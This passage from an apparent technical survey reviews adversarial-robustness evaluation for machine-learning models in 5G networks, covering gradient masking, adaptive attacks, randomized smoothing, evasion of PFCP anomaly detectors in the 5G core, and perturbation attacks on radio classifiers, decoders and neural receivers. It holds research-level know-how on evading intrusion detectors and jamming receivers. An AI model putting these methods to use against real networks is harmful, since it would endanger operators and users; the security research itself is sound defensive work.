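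A plot of accuracy against perturbation size needs a second line for random noise of the same size. In Zolotukhin and colleagues' test of a modulation classifier, noise at 10% of the signal's norm reduced accuracy by 3% of its original value, while projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced it by 95%. At 100% of the norm, noise alone reduced accuracy by 75%. A large drop at that size is weak evidence of vulnerability to adversarial examples, since an ordinary jammer could cause most of it.

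Intrusion detectors should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more altered attacks and makes the model look robust, but raising the rate from 5% to 20% in the worked example would give analysts 14,850 more false alarms. The assessor should set each threshold on unaltered benign traffic and keep it fixed during the attack. The assessor should also report clean performance, meaning performance on unaltered inputs, beside every attacked result, because a relative increase alone can make the effect look larger than it is. Zolotukhin and colleagues' decoder for convolutional codes had a bit error rate of 4.09% without an attack, so a 261% increase under PGD raised it to about 15%.

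Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) studied a defence that classifies many copies of a network flow, each with random noise added to its features, and takes the most common label. For one model, adding noise to the features an attacker controls scored 55 percentage points higher than adding it to one random set of the same size. Over ten random sets, the average lead was 26 points, plus or minus 19.

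Li's results also show why competing defences should each be tested with a model trained for them. The new method beat ordinary noise on all features by 72 points when both used a model trained for the new method. The lead shrank to 19 points when ordinary noise was tested with a model trained for it.

### How tests overstate robustness

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defence to try as hard as they can to break it. They also list checks for common mistakes, but passing every check does not prove that a model is robust.

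#### Hidden gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but small perturbations still change the model's prediction. Rounding, randomness and functions that flatten out can all cause it. Training only on examples from a single-step attack such as FGSM can also cause it.

The linear detector from the earlier sections shows that this gives little protection. It gives the flow (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) a score of 0.28, and FGSM gets the flow labelled benign once ε exceeds 0.175. Suppose the designer multiplies every score by 1,000 before converting it into a probability. No label changes, because every score keeps its sign. But the probability that the flow is malicious is now 1 to the computer's full precision, so the loss and its gradient are both zero and FGSM leaves the flow unchanged. ZOO also fails, because the nearby inputs it tries get a probability of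 1 too. HopSkipJump still finds the same boundary, because it uses only labels. An attacker can also use FGSM again by taking gradients of the raw score instead of the probability.

Several comparisons can expose masking:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should beat attacks that use only queries, transfer or random noise, with few exceptions on individual inputs.
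- Success should never fall as the budget grows.
- With no limit on the perturbation, success should reach 100%.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also examines the loss itself. For an undefended model, the loss rises quickly along the gradient and stays high. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) ran similar checks on an image defence and concluded that the model was truly robust, but such checks cannot establish that.

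The last check in the list needs adapting for networks, because an attacker who cannot change the features a detector relies on may fail at any perturbation budget, even when the attack is working correctly. The assessor should let the attack change every feature for this check, then restore the restrictions.

In some published 5G results, PGD did less damage than attacks that should be weaker. At Zolotukhin and colleagues' largest perturbation budget, FGSM cut the channel estimator's sum-rate by 84% and PGD by only 21%. Against one beam selector, HopSkipJump cut the sum-rate by 84% and PGD by 59%. Two possible reasons are gradient masking and a mismatch in objectives, since the attacks maximised the models' prediction errors while the researchers measured the data rate. Either way, the PGD figures understate what a white-box attacker could do.

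#### Searches that stop too early

PGD cannot move any feature further than the number of steps times the step size, so ten steps of 0.01 can move it by at most 0.1, even if the perturbation budget is 0.2. Even when the steps can cover the full budget, PGD may stop before it finds the best perturbation. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps and confirming that doubling the steps does not raise it. For common image tests, they report that white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They also suggest using at least ten random starting points.

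An attacker with a copy of the model can run as many steps as they like on their own computer, so assessors have no reason to cap the number of steps in the threat model. Assessors can reasonably limit queries to a live detector, as long as they present the result as robustness within that limit.

#### Relying on one attack

Counting an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it requires a result for each input, not just a success rate for each attack. Two attacks that each fool a detector on half the flows may together fool it on anything from half of them to all of them. The metric is:

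worst-case accuracy = #(f gives the correct label under every attack tried) / N

The attacks used to test a model should include some that the developers did not use in training, since a model can learn to resist one attack algorithm without becoming robust in general.

#### Defences that nobody tried to break

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack around it. Carlini and colleagues treat such attacks as the central test of any defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. The defender may keep a secret, but only one that is easy to replace and that queries cannot reveal.

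The attack depends on the defence:

- If the model rounds or cleans its inputs, the attacker applies that step when running the model but treats it as if it changed nothing when calculating gradients.
- If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Fixing the randomness first shows whether the attack works at all.
- If a filter rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker searches for a perturbation that gets past the filter and the model together.

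The assessor should also run each attack on the undefended model, because an attack that fails there is probably faulty.

Alatawi's best defence, an ensemble trained on adversarial examples, cut the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.03. However, all the test examples were made by attacking a separate, undefended neural network with the same eight algorithms used to make the training examples. A second model could identify with 97% accuracy which algorithm had produced an example, so the ensemble may partly have learned to recognise traces of the algorithms. Alatawi limits the conclusion to examples transferred from another model. An adaptive test would run an attack such as HopSkipJump directly against the ensemble.

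### The price of a defence

The operator pays for any loss of clean performance every day, whether or not anyone attacks. A simple measure is:

clean-performance ratio = undefended clean performance / defended clean performance

A ratio of 1 means the defence does not change accuracy. In the slicing case study described earlier, removing two features stopped the attack but lowered accuracy from 1.00 to about 0.67, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is less useful when accuracy is high. A fall from 99% to 97% gives a ratio of only 1.02, although the model makes three times as many errors.

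Whether the defence is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on how common attacks are. Suppose it raises accuracy on altered inputs from 20% to 70%. If all errors are equally harmful, it reduces total harm only when more than about 3.8% of inputs are altered. A missed intrusion usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which lowers that threshold.

### Certified robustness

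Attack tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's output for a given input. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues considered certified defences suitable only for images or for models where the attacker can modify the whole feature space. Researchers have since applied certified defences to network traffic.

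Li used randomised smoothing, the noise-and-vote method mentioned above, on two large language models that read flow records as text. The procedure for each flow is:

- Make 20 copies with random noise of standard deviation σ on the features the attacker directly controls, and find the most common label.
- Make 200 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
- From this count, calculate p, a lower limit on the label's true probability under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
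- If p is above one half, certify the label within a radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

The radius is:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. No change to those features with a Euclidean norm up to R can alter the smoothed detector's label. Even if all 200 copies agree, p is only 0.966, so with σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed about 0.456. Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of all inputs that get the correct label with R at least r, so a refusal to answer counts as a failure.

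R must reach 0.05√n to cover an attacker who can change each controlled feature by 0.05. For Li's three datasets, that is between 0.187 and 0.260. On two of them, 55% to 100% of the flows met this standard, but fewer than 4% did on RT-IoT2022, which contains IoT traffic. Training with four noisy copies of each flow instead of two raised the RT-IoT2022 share to about 65%, since smoothing could not certify many flows until the models had learned to tolerate the noise.

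Li's certificates cover only part of what an attacker can do. Setting a TCP flag changes that feature from 0 to 1, a change more than twice the largest possible certified radius at σ = 0.25. The guarantee also assumes that all other features stay the same, but padding or delaying packets can shift averages that Li treats as outside the attacker's direct control. Each certified answer takes 220 runs of a large language model, a heavy load for a detector on a busy link.

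*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies traffic models against packet padding, packet delays and the insertion of dummy packets, which are closer to a real attacker's actions. It works with different kinds of model and different ways of representing a flow.

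## A worked assessment of anomaly detectors in the 5G core

Manca and colleagues applied most of the steps described so far to anomaly detectors for the 5G core. They wrote guidelines for training and testing such detectors, trained 16 of them, measured how well they caught ordinary attacks, and then altered the attacks to avoid detection. Their attacker is already inside the core, whereas the attacker in Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, which concerned radio access and network management, did not need to break in.

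### PFCP and the five attacks

In the 5G core, the session management function (SMF) determines how the network treats each user's traffic, and the user plane function (UPF) forwards it. The SMF instructs the UPF through the Packet Forwarding Control Protocol (PFCP), whose messages create, change and delete the forwarding rules for each session. According to Manca and colleagues, PFCP does not authenticate these messages, so a UPF may act on a forged one from anyone who can reach it.

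Reaching the 5G core is the hard part of such an attack. In *Explainable Anomaly Detection in 5G Networks through Continuous Time Graphs*, Hoger and Owezarski (2026) note that nearly all published attacks of this kind require an earlier foothold. An attacker might get one through a flaw in a network slice, through the computer that hosts a core function, or by physically tampering with a base station.

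The attacks came from 5G-Attacks, a dataset that Duchesne, Blaise and colleagues published in 2025. It has five classes of PFCP attack:

- Flood: a mass of session requests and heartbeat messages exhausts the functions that must process them.
- Deletion: forged requests end active sessions and cut users off.
- Modification: forged changes to the forwarding rules make the UPF drop or misdirect traffic.
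- Restoration-TEID: forged recovery messages carry invalid tunnel identifiers, so the control and forwarding functions disagree about where traffic should go.
- PDN-0 fault: contradictory session details exploit weak checking in the UPF and make sessions fail.

### Guidelines and data

Four of the guidelines concern training. The developer should leave out IP addresses and port numbers, because a detector that learns them treats every new address as an anomaly and may classify a familiar device as normal after an attacker has taken it over. The remaining features should belong to the protocol under attack. The developer should convert them to stable numbers, fill in missing values and test the effect of scaling. The developer should also train the detector on normal traffic only, because future attacks are unknown.

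The other three concern evaluation. Normal test traffic should come from different sessions than the training traffic, and attacks should be as rare as they are in practice. Results should cover each class of attack separately. The assessor should also test against attackers who adapt to the detector.

After removing TCP and ICMP traffic and uninformative fields, Manca and colleagues kept 33 of 70 features. The training set had 21,341 normal packets and no attacks. The test set had 4,732 normal packets and 1,085 attack packets, of which 1,026 were floods, 22 restoration attacks, 13 deletions, 12 modifications and 12 PDN-0 faults. Attacks made up 19% of the test packets, far more than the guidelines recommend.

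### The detectors and the attacker

The 12 individual detectors use different measures of how unusual a packet is. HBOS, for example, builds a histogram of each feature and adds up how rare the packet's values are. The k-nearest-neighbours detector (kNN) measures the distance to the most similar training packets, and an isolation forest counts how many random splits it takes to separate a packet from the rest. Each of the four ensembles passes the scores of five detectors to a support vector machine, a classifier that makes the final decision. All four include HBOS, kNN and INNE.

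The attacker can inject or forge PFCP messages but does not know the detector's design or parameters. They do have the feature extractor, and they see both the alarms and the anomaly scores, from which they can infer the alarm threshold τ. If D is the detector's score and F the feature extractor, the attacker starts from a detected packet and looks for an altered packet p' that solves:

minimise max(0, D(F(p')) − τ)

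The search succeeds and stops when this reaches zero. It can change only the features in a set J, which Manca and colleagues chose by hand so that the packet would still comply with the protocol and cause the intended harm.

Random search replaced the values in J once, using values from earlier forged traffic. Differential evolution and an evolution strategy, two versions of genetic search, could each make 100 queries per packet.

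### Clean and attacked results

The table gives the F1 score on unaltered traffic and the evasion rate of whichever genetic search did better. "Scaled" means the researchers rescaled each numerical feature with a method that limits the influence of extreme values.

| Detector | F1, unscaled | Evasion, unscaled | F1, scaled | Evasion, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 0.978 | 98.4% | 0.903 | 0% |
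| COPOD | 0.534 | 0% | 0.549 | 0% |
| ECOD | 0.628 | 0% | 0.636 | 0% |
| Feature bagging | 0.647 | 100% | 0.408 | 98.4% |
| kNN | 0.695 | 100% | 0.695 | 0% |
| LOF | 0.560 | 100% | 0.523 | 100% |
| Isolation forest | 0.771 | 49.0% | 0.783 | 0.2% |
| LODA | 0.103 | 100% | 0.359 | 100% |
| INNE | 0.694 | 100% | 0.695 | 100% |
| PCA | 0.495 | 0% | 0.496 | 0% |
| ABOD | 0.695 | 100% | 0.694 | 0% |
| GMM | 0.419 | 0% | 0.589 | 0% |
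| Ensemble with ABOD and PCA | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.988 | 98.4% |
| Ensemble with GMM and PCA | 0.997 | 98.4% | 0.992 | 50.0% |
| Ensemble with LOF and PCA | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.992 | 50.0% |
| Ensemble with LOF and feature bagging | 0.999 | 100% | 0.973 | 100% |

The unscaled ensembles were almost perfect on ordinary attacks but detected very few altered ones. Genetic search never evaded PCA, COPOD, ECOD or GMM, but these are poor detectors. PCA, for instance, raised false alarms on 31% of normal packets. Scaled HBOS appears to be the best compromise.

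Manca and colleagues conclude that scaling generally improves robustness. It did for HBOS, kNN, ABOD and the isolation forest, but LOF, LODA, INNE and one ensemble stayed at 100% evasion. Scaling may not be the only cause of the improvements. ECOD scores how extreme a value is by its rank, which rescaling does not change. Its AUC (a measure of how well scores separate attacks from normal traffic) still rose from 0.870 to 0.884, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs.

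### What zero evasion means

kNN missed 47% of the attacks before anyone altered them, yet random search had an evasion rate of 0% against it. Manca and colleagues define the evasion rate as the share of altered attack packets that the detector labels benign. If that included packets the detector had already missed, kNN's rate should have been near 47%. Their formal description of the attack assumes a packet that the detector catches at first, so the denominator is almost certainly the detected attacks only. If the missed packets stay missed, the share of all attacks that get through is:

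1 − recall × (1 − evasion rate)

where recall is the share of unaltered attacks that the detector catches. For scaled kNN this is 1 − 0.533 × 1, or 47%. A repeat should report both figures.

The same correction applies to scaled HBOS. Its recall of 0.946 equals the share of floods among the test attacks, and the per-class results confirm that it detected every flood packet and no other attacks. Its 0% evasion rate therefore applies only to floods.

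| Scaled detector | False alarms | Flood | Deletion | Modification | PDN-0 fault | Restoration | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 12% | 100% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 50% | 0.2% |
| kNN | under 0.1% | 52% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GMM | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ensemble with LOF and PCA | 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

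On this evidence, scaled kNN is arguably a better detector than scaled HBOS. It caught four of the five classes at least in part, with about one false alarm in the whole test. Missing half the packets in a flood hardly matters, because a few alarms are enough to reveal it, but a single missed deletion request can cut a user off. F1 gives every packet the same weight, so it ranks scaled HBOS higher. It also does not show that three of the four scaled ensembles missed every deletion attack.

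A repeat of this assessment should count whole attacks as well as packets, and include far more than 12 or 13 examples of the rarer classes. Even the 1,026 flood packets may not provide much independent evidence. Seven unscaled detectors caught 52% of them, and several evasion rates are also close to one half. The flood mixes session requests with heartbeats, so the detectors may recognise only one of the two message types. If so, hundreds of nearly identical packets amount to only a few distinct tests.

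Scaled HBOS wrongly flagged 3.4% of normal packets. In this test, 86% of its alarms were real, but if only one packet in 1,000 were an attack, about 3% would be. Scaled GMM flagged about a third of normal traffic and scaled kNN almost none, so a repeat of the test should also set all the detectors to the same false-alarm rate.

### How strong the search was

Genetic search had 100 tries per packet and random search had one, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain the gap in their results. The unscaled ensembles caught all 1,085 unaltered attack packets, and caught them all again after one random change to each. If those tries were independent, the average chance of success per try was probably below 3/1,085, or 0.28%. At that rate, 100 random tries per packet would have got at most about 24% of the packets past the detectors, while genetic search got at least 98.4% through.

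Genetic search may have had another advantage. Random search used only values seen in earlier forged traffic. Differential evolution adds scaled differences between candidates, which can produce values that no recorded packet contained and that a real UPF might reject. A repeat should give random search the same 100 queries and restrict both methods to the same list of valid values.

The 0% evasion rates under genetic search are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because each of the two searches can miss evasions that the other finds. Against scaled feature bagging, differential evolution succeeded 98.4% of the time and the evolution strategy 1.3%. Against one scaled ensemble, the evolution strategy succeeded 98.4% of the time and differential evolution 50.0%. Both searches may therefore have missed ways past the detectors with 0% evasion.

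An assessor could settle the question for HBOS without a search. The score is a sum with one term for each feature, so an attacker changing only the features in J gets the lowest score by setting each of them to its most common value. If the resulting packet still triggers an alarm, no change to J can evade the detector. Otherwise, the assessor has to check whether the packet is valid.

Manca and colleagues call their attacker realistic because the detector's internal details stay hidden, but an intruder who can forge PFCP messages would not necessarily see its anomaly scores. The attack should also be tested using only the detector's alarms, to show how much the result depends on access to the scores.

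### Labelled attacks in the validation set

Manca and colleagues state that the validation set, on which they trained the ensembles' final classifiers, contains no malicious packets, but their table lists 1,085. The table is more plausible, because a two-label classifier needs examples of both labels and because they chose its settings by F1, which means little without attacks. The ensembles therefore probably learned from labelled examples of all five classes. If so, their advantage over the individual detectors on clean traffic would come partly from this extra information, and the results would not show how the ensembles handle a new kind of attack.

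The validation and test sets also have the same number of attacks, and their counts of normal packets differ by one, which suggests that the researchers split one pool in half. If they split it packet by packet, parts of the same flood or session could be in both halves. The researchers warn in their guidelines that testing on sessions from the training data gives near-perfect results by construction. A repeat of the assessment should keep each session in one set, and leave one attack class out of the ensembles' training to see whether they still detect it.

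### From altered features to working attacks

No one sent the altered packets over a network. Manca and colleagues acknowledge this and propose to generate executable traffic for a testbed. Converting the altered records into traffic should be easier than it is for flow records, because each record describes one packet and many features are fields in that packet. Researchers would still have to replay the traffic to confirm that an altered deletion request ends its target session. Until then, the evasion rates apply only to feature records that the researchers judged feasible.

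Detectors that look at one packet at a time can't recognize some of these attacks, because a forged deletion request can be identical to a real one and be wrong only in its timing or sender. Hoger and Owezarski compared attack messages with similar benign ones in their own PFCP data and found exact matches for both deletion floods and session-establishment floods. An attacker doesn't need an adversarial example when the original message already looks normal. These matches may explain why most of the individual detectors missed every deletion.

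Their dataset would be a good basis for a repeat. It contains four hours of traffic from an open-source 5G core and simulated devices, with about 1.2 million benign messages and 130,000 attack messages. The attacks occur at random times, and for each one the benign traffic includes procedures that produce comparable messages. The older *5GC PFCP Intrusion Detection Dataset*, in which the attacker is a malicious insider, has 7,199 labelled flows and four types of attack, according to *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025). It is less suitable. Hoger and Owezarski found that its benign traffic consists only of users' data, so a detector could score well by learning to tell control messages from web browsing.

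Hoger and Owezarski also trained detectors that consider the order of messages and which functions exchange them. The best had an AUC of 0.95 but processed only 23 packets a second, while the test network carried 29. They did not test it against altered traffic. Evading it should be harder than evading a detector that examines single packets, because an attacker would have to disguise a whole sequence of messages. Repeating the assessment on this detector could measure how much harder.

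### The core's analytics function

The core also has a standard function for predictive models, the network data analytics function (NWDAF), which collects data from other core functions and sends them its analyses. The version in *LLM-Enabled NWDAF* (2026) predicts which cell a device will move to next, how long it will stay registered and how the number of active users will change. In *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025), the SMF acts on such analyses automatically, so a wrong prediction could change how the network handles sessions before an engineer sees it.

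Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, attacked a model of the kind an NWDAF might use to predict device movement. They simulated five days of movement over an Indian operator's base-station map, with 10,000 devices for each of three movement patterns. The model had to predict both the next base station and roughly how long the device would stay there. It was right 75.2% of the time for office workers, 44.8% for taxi-like movement and 37.6% for street vendors.

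In the most effective attack, pairs of devices with the same cloned identity took turns connecting from different places, so one subscriber appeared to jump back and forth. With 100 hostile devices, accuracy for the office-worker pattern fell from 75% to 40%. Carrying a group of devices along a route had little effect and slightly raised accuracy for the taxi pattern, because the group was easier to predict than the taxis.

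Average accuracy fell to 40% because the hostile devices added many events that the model predicted badly. Even if the model got all of these events wrong, they would have to make up about 47% of the total to cause a drop this large. Al Atiiq and colleagues found no noticeable change in accuracy for legitimate devices, so the direct harm is limited to resources reserved for devices that never arrive.

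Al Atiiq and colleagues see a larger danger if the operator sees the average fall, concludes that people's habits have changed, and retrains the model on the hostile data. They give no results for a retrained model, so this harm is still a hypothesis. They showed that a simple clustering method could separate the hostile devices, which stayed at each base station for a constant time. An attacker could vary the times, but longer stays produce fewer false events and weaken the attack. They left that trade-off for later work.

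## Findings for models that process radio signals

Anyone with a transmitter can add a signal to a radio model's input, without an account on the network or access to its equipment. Controlling the form in which that signal reaches the receiver is much harder, and published results vary widely depending on whether the researchers accounted for this difficulty.

Researchers have attacked models for seven kinds of task:

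- Modulation recognition labels a signal's modulation, such as QPSK.
- Channel estimation predicts how the path between two antennas weakens and rotates a signal. A base station with many antennas needs this to aim its transmissions.
- Beam selection picks the best narrow direction in which to send. Measuring every beam takes time, so a model predicts the best one from a few measurements.
- Decoding recovers a message from noisy bits, using redundant bits that the transmitter added.
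- Jamming detection decides whether someone is interfering on purpose.
- Transmitter fingerprinting identifies a device by the slight distortions that its imperfect components leave in its signal.
- A neural receiver replaces several stages of a conventional receiver with one network. For each bit it outputs a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), whose sign gives the bit's likely value and whose size gives the confidence. A conventional decoder then does the rest.

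### The first attacks

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a convolutional neural network that classifies the modulation of radio signals. For each signal, they used binary search to find the shortest gradient step towards each wrong label that changed the classifier's output, then kept the shortest of these steps. When the attacker knew both the model and the signal, a perturbation about as strong as the background noise could make the classifier mislabel every signal.

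One attack on a radio signal classifier does not require knowing each signal in advance. It calculates the gradient directions for a set of signals and uses the direction they have most in common as a universal perturbation, which can be added to any signal. Calculating this from 50 signals took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the usual algorithm. At a tenth of the signal's power, the perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power reduced it much less. A perturbation calculated on a different network and shifted in time by a random number of samples worked nearly as well, so the attacker did not need to know the classifier's network or synchronize with the signal.

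In these simulations, an attacker therefore seemed to need neither access to the model nor exact timing, but the perturbation reached the classifier without any distortion from a wireless channel.

### Allowing for the attacker's channel

In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) sent the perturbation through a simulated channel with fading, obstacles and signal loss over distance. At low power, an attack designed without accounting for this channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy.

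An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it in two ways. Dividing each sample of the perturbation by the channel's effect on it makes the perturbation arrive in the intended shape. Multiplying each sample by the complex conjugate of that effect undoes the phase rotation and puts more power into the samples the channel carries best. Suppose the channel passes one sample at full strength and another at a tenth, and the attacker wants to raise both equally. With a transmit power of 1, division delivers about 0.1 on each sample, because nearly all the power goes into the weak one. Multiplication delivers 0.995 on the strong sample and 0.01 on the weak one, so its total effect is about five times as large if the classifier weighs both samples equally. Multiplication also worked better than division in the simulations.

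Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. An attacker who knew the channel and made a universal perturbation from 40 collected signals did more damage than attackers who knew the signal but only the channel's statistics. When the attacker knew neither the signal nor the exact channel, and used a substitute network with one extra layer, the attack at high power did about as well as one that ignored the channel.

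A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. Kim and colleagues could fool both receivers with one transmission, but only if they knew both channels. They assumed perfect timing in all their attacks.

### Eight tasks compared

Zolotukhin and colleagues made the broadest early comparison, testing 16 attacks against models for eight 5G tasks at three limits on perturbation size. They used simulated data for seven of the tasks and measurements from real equipment for the eighth, jamming detection. They added each perturbation directly to the model's input.

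The table gives results for the middle budget, 10% of the average signal's norm. Changes are relative to performance without an attack. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a version of BIM that also uses earlier gradients.

| Task | Without attack | Random noise | Strongest white-box attack | Strongest black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation recognition | 55.17% accuracy | −2.8% | −96.3% (BIM) | −65.0% (HopSkipJump) |
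| Channel estimation | 99.02% of ideal data rate | −0.02% | −4.2% (MIM) | −1.4% (Boundary) |
| Beam selection from some of the beams | 98.21% of ideal data rate | +0.03% | −6.9% (BIM) | −4.6% (Boundary) |
| Beam selection from sub-6 GHz channels | 87.04% of ideal data rate | −0.8% | −63.1% (BIM) | −48.6% (HopSkipJump) |
| Decoding, convolutional code | 4.09% of bits wrong | +5.8% | +265% (BIM) | +120% (Boundary) |
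| Decoding, LDPC code | 7.81% of bits wrong | +4.0% | +107% (PGD) | +75% (Boundary) |
| Decoding, polar code | 10.94% of bits wrong | +1.1% | +49.6% (BIM) | +4.6% (Boundary) |
| Jamming detection | 100% accuracy | −7.8% | −59.1% (BIM) | −59.1% (HopSkipJump) |

For modulation recognition, FGSM cut accuracy by 79.5%. PGD cut it by 95.4%, from 55% to about 2.5%, well below the 9% expected from random guessing among 11 labels. The starting accuracy was low probably because the noise is stronger than the signal at half of the dataset's noise levels.

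The decoders were small and handled messages of only 16 or 50 bits, so their error rates are weak evidence of how decoders would perform on the much longer codes in 5G.

#### Why the tasks differ

Much of the difference comes from how much harm an error does. A modulation label is either right or wrong, and a receiver that picks the wrong one may recover nothing. By contrast, a slightly wrong channel estimate does little harm, because the data rate grows only logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio. Even an error that halves this ratio lowers the data rate by at most one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth.

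The two beam selectors had the same kind of network and the same output, so the difference between them probably comes from their inputs. One used the signal strength of a quarter of the candidate beams. The other predicted the best beam at 28 GHz from channels at 3.5 GHz. That relationship is less direct, and the model's rate was already 13% below the ideal before any attack.

These explanations fit the numbers, but Zolotukhin and colleagues did not test them. An attack aimed at the data rate instead of the prediction error could do more damage to channel estimation than the 4.2% in the table.

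#### Two kinds of error in jamming detection

The jamming detector used only four inputs: average received power, average signal power, average noise power and signal-to-noise ratio. One attack, NewtonFool, cut its accuracy by 44.2% at every perturbation budget by making normal signals look like jamming. No other attack had any effect at the smallest budget, so NewtonFool may have changed the inputs by more than the budget allowed.

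Several other attacks also levelled off at an accuracy loss of about 44%, probably because normal signals made up that share of the test and the attacks made the detector label everything as jamming. A jammer who wants to stay hidden needs the detector to label jamming as normal, and accuracy does not distinguish between the two errors. If this reading is right, BIM and HopSkipJump must have hidden at least some jamming, because they cut accuracy by 59.1%, more than mislabelling every normal signal would.

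A jammer also probably could not produce the altered measurements. It can lower the measured noise only by jamming less. The signal-to-noise ratio follows from two of the other measurements, so an attack that changes all four separately can describe a signal that cannot exist.

Zolotukhin and colleagues concluded that a real attacker would normally not see the exact inputs or the outputs of these models. They considered universal perturbations the attacker's best chance and left them for later work.

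### Neural decoders

In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) compared newer decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, with conventional ones, sum-product and min-sum. The newer decoders are transformers, the type of network used in language models. The conventional ones are versions of belief propagation, a standard algorithm that repeatedly passes estimates between the bits and the code's parity checks.

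The researchers calculated perturbations against ECCT and applied them to all four decoders. The table shows how many codewords each decoder processed per failure, for a 121-bit LDPC code at a low noise level (6 dB).

| Decoder | No attack | Random perturbation | Universal perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
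| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |

Without an attack, CrossMPT was slightly better than sum-product. Under PGD, it failed about 180 times as often, although the perturbation was made for a different network.

In the random column, ECCT fails three times as often as in the clean result, which is more than the perturbation's size should cause. Lei and colleagues describe the perturbation as having a thousandth of the signal's energy, though their formula implies only a millionth. Even a thousandth would raise the total noise by only about 0.5%, or 0.02 dB. ECCT's failure rate changes about 80-fold over a full decibel, so 0.02 dB should add roughly 10% to its failures. Added Gaussian noise has the same effect on the decoder as the channel's own noise, so something else probably differed between these runs. It is therefore safer to compare PGD with the random perturbation than with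 the clean result. ECCT still fails about 210 times as often under PGD as under the random perturbation.

The conventional decoders did well here, but they were tested only against perturbations designed for ECCT. An attack aimed directly at the sum-product decoder might do better, though a study of neural receivers shows why this would be difficult with the usual attack algorithms.

### Neural receivers

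*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) tested two neural receivers in a simulated 5G uplink: the NeuralReceiver from the Sionna simulator (about 4.9 million parameters) and a reduced version of DeepRx (0.64 million). Each passed its log-likelihood ratios to a standard 5G LDPC decoder that ran ten rounds of belief propagation. The researchers "unrolled" the decoder by writing these rounds out as successive layers, so that gradients could pass back through them.

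The usual attacks appeared to fail, because PGD with 100 steps and a single-step gradient attack each spoiled almost the same share of blocks as Gaussian noise of equal power. Saini and colleagues traced this to gradient masking. Belief propagation uses the tanh function, which is nearly flat when the decoder is confident, so each of the early rounds shrank the gradient by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. By the end, the gradient was about 10⁻⁷ for NeuralReceiver and 10⁻⁹ for DeepRx, compared with 10⁻³ for a gradient taken before the decoder.

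They then tried two other quantities for PGD to maximise. One adds up the decoder's errors after every round, so that the early rounds still supply a useful gradient. The other skips the decoder and looks only at the LLRs that enter it:

L = average over all bits of max(0, m − s·ℓ)

Here ℓ is a bit's LLR, s is +1 or −1 according to the bit's true value, and m is a margin that the researchers set to 2. A bit whose LLR has the correct sign and a magnitude of 5 adds nothing to the total. If the magnitude is only 0.5, the bit adds 1.5, and the attack can increase this by pushing the LLR towards the wrong sign. PGD therefore concentrates on bits that the receiver is unsure of or already gets wrong.

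When the attacker knew the transmitter's channel, both methods spoiled nearly every block, even with a perturbation 12 dB weaker than the signal. On channels that the attacker had not seen, the two methods differed greatly at that power:

| Receiver | Blocks lost, errors from every round | Blocks lost, LLRs only |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | 0.014% | 23% |
| DeepRx | 0.0014% | 3% |

The LLR attack needed a perturbation 10 dB below the signal to spoil half of NeuralReceiver's blocks on unseen channels. The other new attack needed a perturbation 5 dB below the signal, and Gaussian noise had to be 1.5 dB below it. The LLR attack therefore needed about a seventh of the power that Gaussian noise did.

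Part of this advantage may arise because the LLR attack put most of its power on the pilots, the known symbols a receiver uses to estimate the channel. Pilots stay in the same place when the channel changes, which explains why the attack carried over to new channels. A conventional jammer could also concentrate on the pilots, so noise spread evenly over the whole signal is a weak baseline. Saini and colleagues did not test the perturbations on a conventional receiver, so their results do not show that neural receivers are more fragile than the equipment they would replace.

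The paper states explicitly that it found a weakness in the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out over the air. Its experiments added the perturbation directly at the two receiving antennas, with perfect timing and frequency. A real attacker's signal would reach both antennas through the attacker's own channel, which limits the combinations of perturbations the antennas can receive.

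Similar assumptions are common in other recent work. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) studies systems in which the transmitter and receivers are neural networks that are trained together. It simulates a fading channel for each attacker but, as a worst case, also assumes that the attackers are synchronised and have extensive information.

### Transmitter fingerprinting

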